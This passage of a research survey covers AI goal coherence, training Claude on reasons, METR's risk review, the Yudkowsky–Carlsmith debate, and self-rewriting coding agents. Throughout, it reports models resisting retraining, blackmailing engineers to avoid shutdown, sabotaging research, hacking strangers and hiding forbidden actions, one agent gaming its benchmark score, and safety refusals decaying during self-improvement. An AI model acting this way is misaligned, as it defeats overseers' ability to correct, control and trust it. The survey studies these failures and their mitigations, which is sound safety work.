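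The utilities fitted the preferences of larger and more capable models better. These models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also valued a gamble at roughly the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. Some of the models' values were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed in future.

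Omohundro had expected coherence to come from self-improvement, but these models had not redesigned themselves. Their coherence seems to have been a by-product of ordinary training. It may also simply reflect that a better text predictor is better at answering as one consistent person would. Answers to a questionnaire show a goal only if the same preferences guide the model when it acts.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested this sort of measurement in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and were much more skeptical of it. They found that the preferences models expressed were highly unstable when the question format changed, and that a model's answers to some cultural questions poorly predicted its answers to others. They also showed that small choices in test design can produce a striking result about a model's values. For instance, a test that forces a model to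 choose between two lives will record a preference even if the model would have called them equal.

An Anthropic experiment found a different kind of instability, in which a model's behavior depended on what it was called, as it would not for an agent with a fixed utility function. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research. It did so much more often when the story gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high for Claude.

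Kutasov and his colleagues think that training attached good behaviour to the character "Claude", and that the model partly dropped that character when it was given another name. If so, the goals belong as much to the character the network is playing as to the network itself, and one network can play many characters. The older theory did not cover this, because each of its agents had a single utility function, stored in a definite part of its code.

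### Whether the older theory predicted resistance to retraining

Researchers have observed Claude 3 Opus acting during training to keep its values from being changed. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted this kind of behaviour long before large language models existed, arguing that an agent judges a change of goals by its current goals. The observation counts in favour of their theory. Wang had argued that an adaptive system's goals would drift with experience, and his account gives no reason to expect a system to defend them during training.

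The prediction was not very precise, though. According to the argument, almost any sufficiently advanced agent will have this tendency, but there is no way to tell from the argument how strong it will be or which models will show it. The argument also depends on the agent pursuing a definite goal, and the experiments with names suggest that these models do so only loosely.

Language models pose another difficulty because their training text includes decades of science fiction about machines that refuse to be altered, along with essays by Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explaining why a machine would refuse. A model might therefore resist because it has reasoned that resistance serves its goals, or because it is imitating the AIs in its training text. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence for imitation. When they trained a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, it became much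 less likely to misbehave in tests of situations the stories did not cover. If resistance and sabotage came purely from calculating what serves a goal, 14 million tokens of fiction should not make so much difference. Both explanations can be partly true, and either one would make it harder for developers to correct a model.

A model that resists modification does not necessarily have bad values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that Claude 3 Opus was probably his favourite model for alignment, despite its resistance. He thought the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and what an average human would want on full reflection was a close call, and said he would probably pick Claude. But he was very worried about future models. A later model could defend bad values by the same means a current one uses to defend good values, and its developers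 may not know whether its values are good or bad.

### Teaching a model reasons

Anthropic sets out the goals it wants Claude to have mainly in a long document called Claude's constitution, which describes the character it hopes Claude will have and explains why. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and could leave a model with mistaken values that it doesn't notice. Anthropic trains the model on this argument, whereas MIRI had looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would leave its shutdown button alone.

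*Teaching Claude Why* tests how well this works. Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and his colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training, rather than accidental rewards for such behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When the model acted on its own in a fictional office with access to email, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do.

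They first trained the model on tens of thousands of situations resembling the tests, keeping only examples in which the AI behaved well. They then changed how the AI in the examples explained itself. Finally, they tried different material, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

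| What Claude Sonnet 4 learned from | Tokens | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

Training the model on thousands of examples of the right action made surprisingly little difference until reasons were added to them, which had a large effect. Training on advice conversations, in which the AI never had to act, worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples and used about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader check for misbehaviour.

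The choice of subject alone was not enough. Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer, rereading it alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewriting it to fit. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

They also trained models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, written in the style of ordinary web text. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Such documents taught the model facts about Claude's character better than question-and-answer conversations did. The researchers think this is because a model learns what is true mainly from documents and learns how to talk from conversations. They warned that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting its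 values.

This is the best evidence so far for the adjustment claim, though the theory involved is modest. Kutasov and colleagues supposed that a model falls back on the characters in its original training text wherever later training leaves a gap. From this they predicted that an unfamiliar name would make behaviour worse and that better stories would improve it, and both predictions held. They formed the theory by studying existing models, as Goertzel had recommended, and took nothing from the study of tiling agents or ideal utility maximisers. The remedy, better stories, looks much like the moral education that Wang expected AGIs to need.

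The tests were limited because their scenarios were fictional and Anthropic was testing its own products. The researchers used older models whose original training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so these models could not have read about it. A newer model may recognise the test and behave well for that reason.

### How far the training carries over

In December 2026 another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had carried out cyber attacks on real people and computers, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

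Kutasov and his colleagues had seen this narrow kind of success in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the blackmail test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Training directly on a safety test can therefore do more harm than good, because the test stops revealing the problem even though much of it remains.

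In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single processor, and kept improving its scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well than the agents. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

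Soares and Fallenstein thought in 2014 that people could not safely delegate alignment work to an AI that might have reason to deceive them. Chen and his colleagues avoided much of that danger by choosing failures that already had public tests, so they could judge each method by a benchmark rather than a human's impression. Their success is compatible with Lindsey's complaint. Developers can now usually reduce a fault they can measure, and the improvement can even carry over to similar situations, but Lindsey's team has to deal with behaviour that appears where nobody thought to measure.

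Nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, as Ajeya Cotra pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has improved the model's goals or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra wrote after a series of incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to report slowing some of their reinforcement learning.

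Even a known incident may not reveal a model's goal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress that the cases of Claude hacking strangers were due to a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim, and Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better. A faulty setup can explain how a model had the opportunity to hack someone, but not why it did so.

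Looking inside the model might settle such questions, and in 2013 Amodei called transparency the linchpin of the debate. Lindsey's team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks. It now puts more effort into work that should help within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong. The team made this change partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading it. Investigators now have partial tools for looking inside models, which neither side could count on in 2013.

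### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without anyone knowing. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how the present models were trained, and a direct assessment of their behaviour. This safety case starts from what people have seen models do, whereas one made twenty years earlier on MIRI's principles would have started from what the system's goal was and why it would stay the same. The limitations listed in the report include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

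In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

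METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. If anything, this arrangement should have made the review more favorable.

The judgement matters for the safety claim because limited capability is the one protection that developers are working to remove. If training had given the models reliably good goals, one could hope that those goals would last as the models grew stronger, but safety that comes from weakness offers no such hope. Both sides would also expect to see this kind of safety at this point, since Yudkowsky never predicted that weak systems would destroy the world.

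### Grown systems and unintended goals

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts from the fact that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, and no longer from agents with neat utility functions. Engineers understand the training program but not the billions of numbers it produces, and they can choose what to reward but not which goals the system will develop.

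Their main comparison is with natural selection, which "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes. One result was a taste for sugar, which guided them to energy-rich food. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Nobody looking at early humans would have predicted that they would want it. They argue that training an AI to be helpful will likewise produce a complicated mix of strange drives, which lead to helpful behaviour in training but to different behaviour once the AI has new options.

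Yudkowsky and Soares add that a large mixture of preferences is likely to include at least one that is open-ended. An AI with such a preference can always satisfy it slightly better by using "a little more matter and energy". They argue that if the AI is also far more capable than people, it will take what it wants, and we will not survive.

They and several colleagues at MIRI made a similar case in a shorter text, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). It adds a reason not to rely on AI staying at human level for long. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. They wrote that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. This repeats the safety claim, but they now think any adequate understanding of the system is missing, not only a theory of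 self-modification.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, replied in a November 2025 essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be. He was about to join Anthropic but wrote for himself. He granted that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would probably create a world with almost nothing of value. He also thought it quite plausible that today's models have alien motivations, but he denied that disaster follows despite both points.

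He thought the comparison with evolution was misleading. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have made them care about it directly. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by honesty and harmlessness very early in training, before developers begin to shape its behaviour. Yudkowsky had said for years that a model can learn a concept without being motivated by it, but it is easier to attach motivation to a concept the model already has.

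Carlsmith also complained that pessimists learn only from the bad cases. If a chatbot's strange outburst is evidence that alignment is hard, he argued, then models' frequent good behavior in unfamiliar situations should be evidence that it is easier. In the bad cases he knew of, models had lied or resisted shutdown for fairly understandable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting a value like harmlessness. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a bizarre long-term goal.

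Carlsmith's central argument is about the kind of motivation that safety needs. He wants an AI to follow instructions the way some people refuse to lie. Such a person judges each act by whether it is a lie, and won't tell one now even if that means telling five later. Similarly, the AI would shut down when told to, even if it could follow many more instructions by staying on. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine an AI that ranks possible futures. An AI of that kind that tried to *maximise* its obedience over time would have a reason to resist shutdown.

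This also affects the argument for goal preservation. Everitt and colleagues proved their theorem for an agent that scores the futures its choices lead to. An agent that only checks whether the present act is permitted has no such reason to protect its rule from later change. Yudkowsky has long held that such agents are incoherent and exploitable, and that powerful AIs will therefore not be like them. Carlsmith answers that coherence theorems allow preferences to change over time, and that an agent may lose little by being exploited occasionally. People usually improve their chances of success more by working on their energy and charm than by making themselves immune to clever bets.

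An AI of this kind can tolerate mistakes that would be fatal in one that ranks futures. Carlsmith compares it to a program that recognises cats, which can be reliable enough to use even though it fails on doctored pictures that would fool no human. An AI's reasons for refusing to seize power may likewise be odd, so long as it refuses in the situations it meets. Even an AI with one open-ended preference has to weigh that preference against its aversion to the means and the risk of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore this only by assuming that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. That assumption is reasonable for a vastly superhuman system but not for the systems that will come first.

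Carlsmith concedes that customers will want AIs that pursue results over years, such as making money, and that any rule against breaking the law will then get in the way. He also grants that a capable AI told not to lie may find a way to reach the same end without lying. Strange motivations also make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and it may have to behave well the first time a failure would be irreversible. He calls relying on such systems extremely dangerous and wants to use them mainly to find something better.

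### What the evidence decides between them

The evidence supports Carlsmith's view about concepts. The advice experiment shows that training can attach behaviour to human moral concepts with only three million tokens of text, which would not be enough if developers had to build the idea of honesty from nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that Kutasov's team measured behaviour, and that many different motives could produce the same good scores.

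The evidence supports his plan less on refusals. The plan depends on models turning down harmful options even when those options would help them finish a task, and in the incidents of 2026, after his essay, models failed to do this. A model can attack a stranger's computer to complete its work without having an alien goal, if it has an ordinary goal and too little aversion to the means. Lindsey's finding that character training often works only in narrow contexts is a further problem for the plan, because refusals have to hold in contexts that nobody foresaw.

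The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for either side. A useful test would give models increasing opportunities to gain power, in situations they could not recognise as tests, and measure whether they refused more or less reliably as they became more capable. Cotra objects that there is no settled method for doing this. Until there is one, experiments on present models provide good evidence that people can adjust goals without a general theory of them, but little evidence about a system powerful enough to choose whether it will be adjusted.

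## Self-improving agents that test changes instead of proving them

Anthropic's researchers chose the texts that changed Claude's behaviour, but other researchers now let an AI system choose and make its own changes. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have needed a proof before each rewrite, whereas these newer systems score the rewritten program on a set of tasks. Testing makes them practical, but a good score guarantees much less than a proof.

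### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, described a system that produces successive generations of coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent rewrites the scaffold but not the model. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

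The system keeps an archive, which at first contains only this agent, and repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. A high score improves an agent's chances and having many working children reduces them, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at the test tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
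4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Many rewrites did serious damage. In the main run, only 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code.

A new agent can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The success-story algorithm would have undone such a change. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score, so a rule of keeping only improvements would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

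### How much the rewriting helped

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rewrites, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, and from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on 50 Polyglot tasks.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, however, the score rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, so nearly a third of the gain disappeared. This often happens when people choose the best of many candidates by a noisy score, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

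To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran versions without them.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always rewrites the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system always rewrites the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

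The score on SWE-bench still reached 39 per cent when the starting agent did all the rewriting, which meant no agent could use its improvements to make further ones. Ordinary trial and error therefore accounted for about 19 of the 30 points gained, and self-improvement in the strict sense added about 11. The archive mattered more, because the version that kept only the latest working agent made almost no progress.

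The new features were modest, and a human programmer might have added them. Agents could now view selected lines of a file, replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the starting scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues took both results as signs that the improvements generalise, though the Polyglot result hardly supports this.

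They also reported that in a separate experiment one agent improved its score without doing the intended task.

### Successors that improve the search

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew exactly how well each agent's descendants would perform could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate this from the few descendants it has tested.

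*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest coding scores of this family. Before an agent rewrites itself, it can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's. With 24 rewrites, an agent built on a small open model went from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on 60 Polyglot tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 per cent with the same model and number of rewrites.

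Liu and colleagues then tested both evolved agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that had not been used to evolve either one. The starting agent scored 16.7 per cent, their evolved agent 26.7, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 13.3. The drop from 16.7 to 13.3 may be due to chance, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent did not improve on the harder benchmark, despite having gained 27 points on the one used to evolve it.

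*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite the procedure that proposes its improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written that procedure for coding, and the agents could not change it. The design also relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at rewriting itself. This is plausible when the task is coding, but getting better at judging research papers does not make an agent a better programmer. A hyperagent combines the program that does the task with the program that makes the changes, and it can edit both.

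One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a human-designed reviewer program. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

Some of the evolved programs kept a record of what they had tried. In one entry, an attempt to make the reviewer less harsh had made it too lenient. The new version accepted 94 per cent of papers and was right about only 52 per cent of them, so the next rewrite added an instruction to reject borderline cases.

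The most important experiment in *Hyperagents* tested whether improvements to the part of a system that makes changes carry over to a new subject. The researchers took systems that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot training, froze that part, and had it develop programs for grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best programs had a median accuracy of 63 per cent, compared with zero for those developed by the original version. Moving only the part that makes changes gave 62 per cent, while moving only the part that does the task gave 10 per cent.

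This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving programs, but it doesn't show a runaway process. After 200 rounds of evolution, the transferred systems reached 64 per cent and systems that started from scratch reached 61, a difference that chance could explain. The transferred skill gave an early advantage but not a clearly higher final score, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not shown self-accelerating improvement.

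In the main experiments, a hyperagent also could not change how the system scored agents or picked parents, so it could not make the scoring of its own work more lenient. Other designs set different limits. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves together with the coding agent, though a full run of the benchmark still follows the review.

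### Whether safety survives when agents update themselves

A coding benchmark does not test whether a rewritten agent still refuses harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their memory, parameters, workflow or tools.

The most surprising result involved memory. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work on SWE-bench for three rounds and write down strategies from its experience, without changing the model's parameters. The agent had refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code before this, but refused only 54.4 per cent when given its notes. Telling it to treat the notes as reference material and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

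In another experiment, researchers had a simulated customer-service agent deal with users for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved steadily until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. After that it associated refunds with high ratings, and its behaviour on the tests suddenly became much worse. Wang's "goal alienation" describes this well, because a means of satisfying customers had begun to work against the purpose it served.

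Changes to parameters did damage more slowly. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. Over 200 training steps, the models' answers to harmful requests gradually became less safe, even when the training problems contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

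Shao and colleagues also had a program redesign how several calls to a model work together on coding tasks. After 20 rounds, the best design made three independent attempts and selected among them. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which suits most programming tasks but makes answers to harmful requests more dangerous.

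None of these agents considered whether a change would affect its goals, so Omohundro's argument did not apply to them. The update procedures selected only for better performance, and any commitment the models had to refusing harmful requests did not protect them. NARS can lose an original goal in much the same way.

Some of the failures in the study came from carelessness rather than drift, and occurred without any self-improvement. When agents prepared software from the internet for their own use, even the best model rejected only 7.28 per cent of 371 samples with hidden malicious code. Asking it to check for danger first raised this to 69 per cent. In a further test of memory, the researchers wrote 40 histories that rewarded bad shortcuts and gave them to seven leading models, most of which then took those shortcuts in over 60 per cent of cases. This shows how easily a memory can mislead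 an agent, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

### When AI does the research for the next AI

A coding agent that rewrites its scaffold is still limited by the model inside it. AI companies run a larger self-improvement loop, in which current models help build the next ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent when writing the code that serves finished models to users. The researchers who used the agents most ran up bills of $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

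These percentages apply only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over. They do not mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research, since people may keep the hardest work and the decisions about what to try for themselves.

Google DeepMind's figures show a similar gap between doing the work and directing it. AI made 91.3 per cent of the company's code changes by September, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. But only 11.9 per cent of requests to add code to the shared code base went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

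In October, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, which the news site Decrypt covered under the headline "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had an unusually good score, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and its own increased investment.

At the end of November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve their successors, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their faster release. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), the systems now help to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find faults, among other tasks.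 Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep overseeing the process.

Both statements can be true, because AI may have taken over much of the work and helped the company release models more often without increasing each year's gain in capability. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it used a measure of capability. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining why his company was doing better against its rivals (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Still, his remarks came later, and AI's contribution may have grown in between.

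Faster research does not speed up everything else. 虎嗅网 notes that a large training run takes months, and that obtaining chips and building data centres can take years. If these take up half the time needed for a new model, even instant research would only double the pace. 虎嗅网 also expects diminishing returns as the easier discoveries run out. Better research might shorten the training runs too, so neither limit is fixed.

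People inside the companies take the loop seriously. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that faster AI progress was creating new dangers. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### What each side had expected

Yudkowsky expected a self-rewriting program to become much more capable suddenly, while Goertzel expected gradual progress. So far the pace fits Goertzel's forecast better. Self-rewriting agents gained tens of percentage points on particular tests, and the large advances came from companies that trained bigger models on more data. Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services is even closer to how these companies work.

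Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the older forecast in a written conversation in 2021. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily in his early writings on the abstract idea of recursive self-improvement and had given too little weight to how messy such ideas become in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake, but he described it differently. He said that in his 2008 debate with Hanson he had concentrated on self-improvement as his strongest argument for rapid progress and had overlooked a duller route, "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress". TPUs are Google's specialised chips for AI.

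Yudkowsky therefore thought his argument was correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the argument had depended on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. Without that premise, he said, it was an incorrect argument about AI. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such premises.

He still held his main claim, that a sufficiently intelligent AGI would improve itself explosively if people lost control of it. He said he had always meant self-improvement as the way an AGI would go far beyond human abilities, not the way AI would first reach them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is far too weak to test this claim, and so are the agents that fail at most of OpenAI's serving-code tasks. The claim is therefore hard to refute with present evidence, but the successes of present self-improving agents also give it little support.

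Ngo argued more generally that people told in 2008 that a revolution in AI was coming should have become less confident in forecasts based on self-improvement, even without knowing what the revolution would be. He thought a further surprise might weaken Yudkowsky's present arguments for extinction in the same way. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be another surprise, but objected to counting on a helpful one. Ngo's point is a good reason to be less certain of disaster, but it doesn't give developers a way to prevent one.

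Goertzel's argument also requires progress to be visible, and the evidence for that is weaker. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish, and two accounts from Google DeepMind, published less than two months apart, gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the work. Researchers could watch the success rate of OpenAI's agents double, but it took only seven months, which left them little time to build a theory.

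### Checking a successor without a proof

Without proofs, the builders of today's self-rewriting agents rely mostly on containment. They set time limits and run the agents in sandboxes, which have little or no access to the internet or the rest of the computer. They also record every change, so people can trace a fault to the agent that introduced it.

These precautions limit the harm a bad successor can do, but they do not show whether a successor has the intended goals. To join the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent needed only to run and be able to edit code. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour when they monitored the agents. But if an agent had become slightly less honest without getting worse at coding, the selection criteria would not have excluded it, and its descendants could have inherited the fault. Liu and colleagues warn that this could happen in their own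 system.

Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in the score. The system could then select safe agents, but it would also search for agents that merely do well on the safety test. Developers could instead keep a test hidden and use it only to reject candidates. Even a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each faulty agent has an independent one in ten chance of passing and the system submits 20 of them, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. Developers would need to limit the number of attempts or keep writing new tests.

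How well a test result holds for the next generation depends on the kind of change. The self-training models declined gradually, so regular tests would have given some warning. The customer-service agent still looked fine at round 50, and developers could not have predicted from that result that it would collapse within ten rounds. For agents like this, they would have to repeat the tests after every change to the memory, or watch for experiences from which the agent could learn a bad lesson.

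A company usually trains a new network for each generation of a large model, so the successor does not inherit its predecessor's goals as copied code. It acquires goals from its own training, for which the older model may have written examples, graded answers or corrected the software. A fault in the older model's judgement could pass to the new one through this work, though good training might also remove it. When a model passes a safety test, the result is therefore much weaker evidence about the successor it helps to build than about the model itself. The same is true of METR's finding that Anthropic's models posed little risk.

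According to 虎嗅网, Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 that the US Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to help develop the next one. This would give people time to examine each model while they can still decide what it will be allowed to work on. The wait would help most if tests could detect a bad goal in that time, but METR's review gives some reason to doubt that they can.
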